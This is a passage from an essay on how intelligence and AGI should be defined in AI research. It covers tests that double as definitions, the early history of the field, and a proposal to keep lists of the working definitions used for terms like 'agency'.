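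A flawed test causes more trouble when it is also the definition. Nguyen describes image classifiers that recognise cows much better on grass than on a beach. If "can recognise cows" meant a high score on pictures of cows in fields, a classifier that looked only for grass might qualify, and its mistakes on the beach would not count against it. A definition should therefore describe the ability, which here is recognising cows wherever they are, and test scores should be treated as evidence of it. Several different tests are better evidence than one, partly because a small change in the choice of tasks can change which method scores best.

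Nguyen nevertheless wants an operational definition of AGI, because developers make faster progress when they have a score to improve. That is an advantage, but a poor definition will speed their progress towards the wrong thing.

### Definitions that come too early

Gardner and Baulin worry that the concept of an agent has already narrowed research. Someone who assumes intelligence belongs to agents will look for separate individuals with beliefs and goals, and may neglect intelligence that arises across a network or from the physical properties of a material.

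The history of AI gives this worry only indirect support. Nguyen notes that the proposal for the 1956 workshop that named the field did not try to define intelligence. Researchers worked on particular abilities, such as reasoning and the use of language, and the technology later advanced very quickly. This shows that AI could progress without an agreed definition, but not that a definition would have slowed it. The lack of a definition also had a drawback, since each group tended to judge progress by its own standards.

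Researchers can avoid both problems by treating their definitions as provisional. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses* discusses a talk by Javier Gomez-Lavin about research on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. He finds that researchers often begin their papers with a broad idea of working memory that includes notions like will and agency, and then measure something much narrower. He would keep the broad words but list the working definitions researchers use, so that everyone can see where they differ and improve them over time.

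The essay suggests making a similar list for "agency" in writing about AI risk. *Rigor in AI* (2025) likewise asks researchers to say which concept they are studying, define it specifically, and avoid terms whose other meanings could mislead. With a list, a reader could see that a paper that opens with a warning about "agents" had tested only small programs in a maze, and could then judge how far the warning applies to a program with a payment card. The list would not make anyone agree, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.
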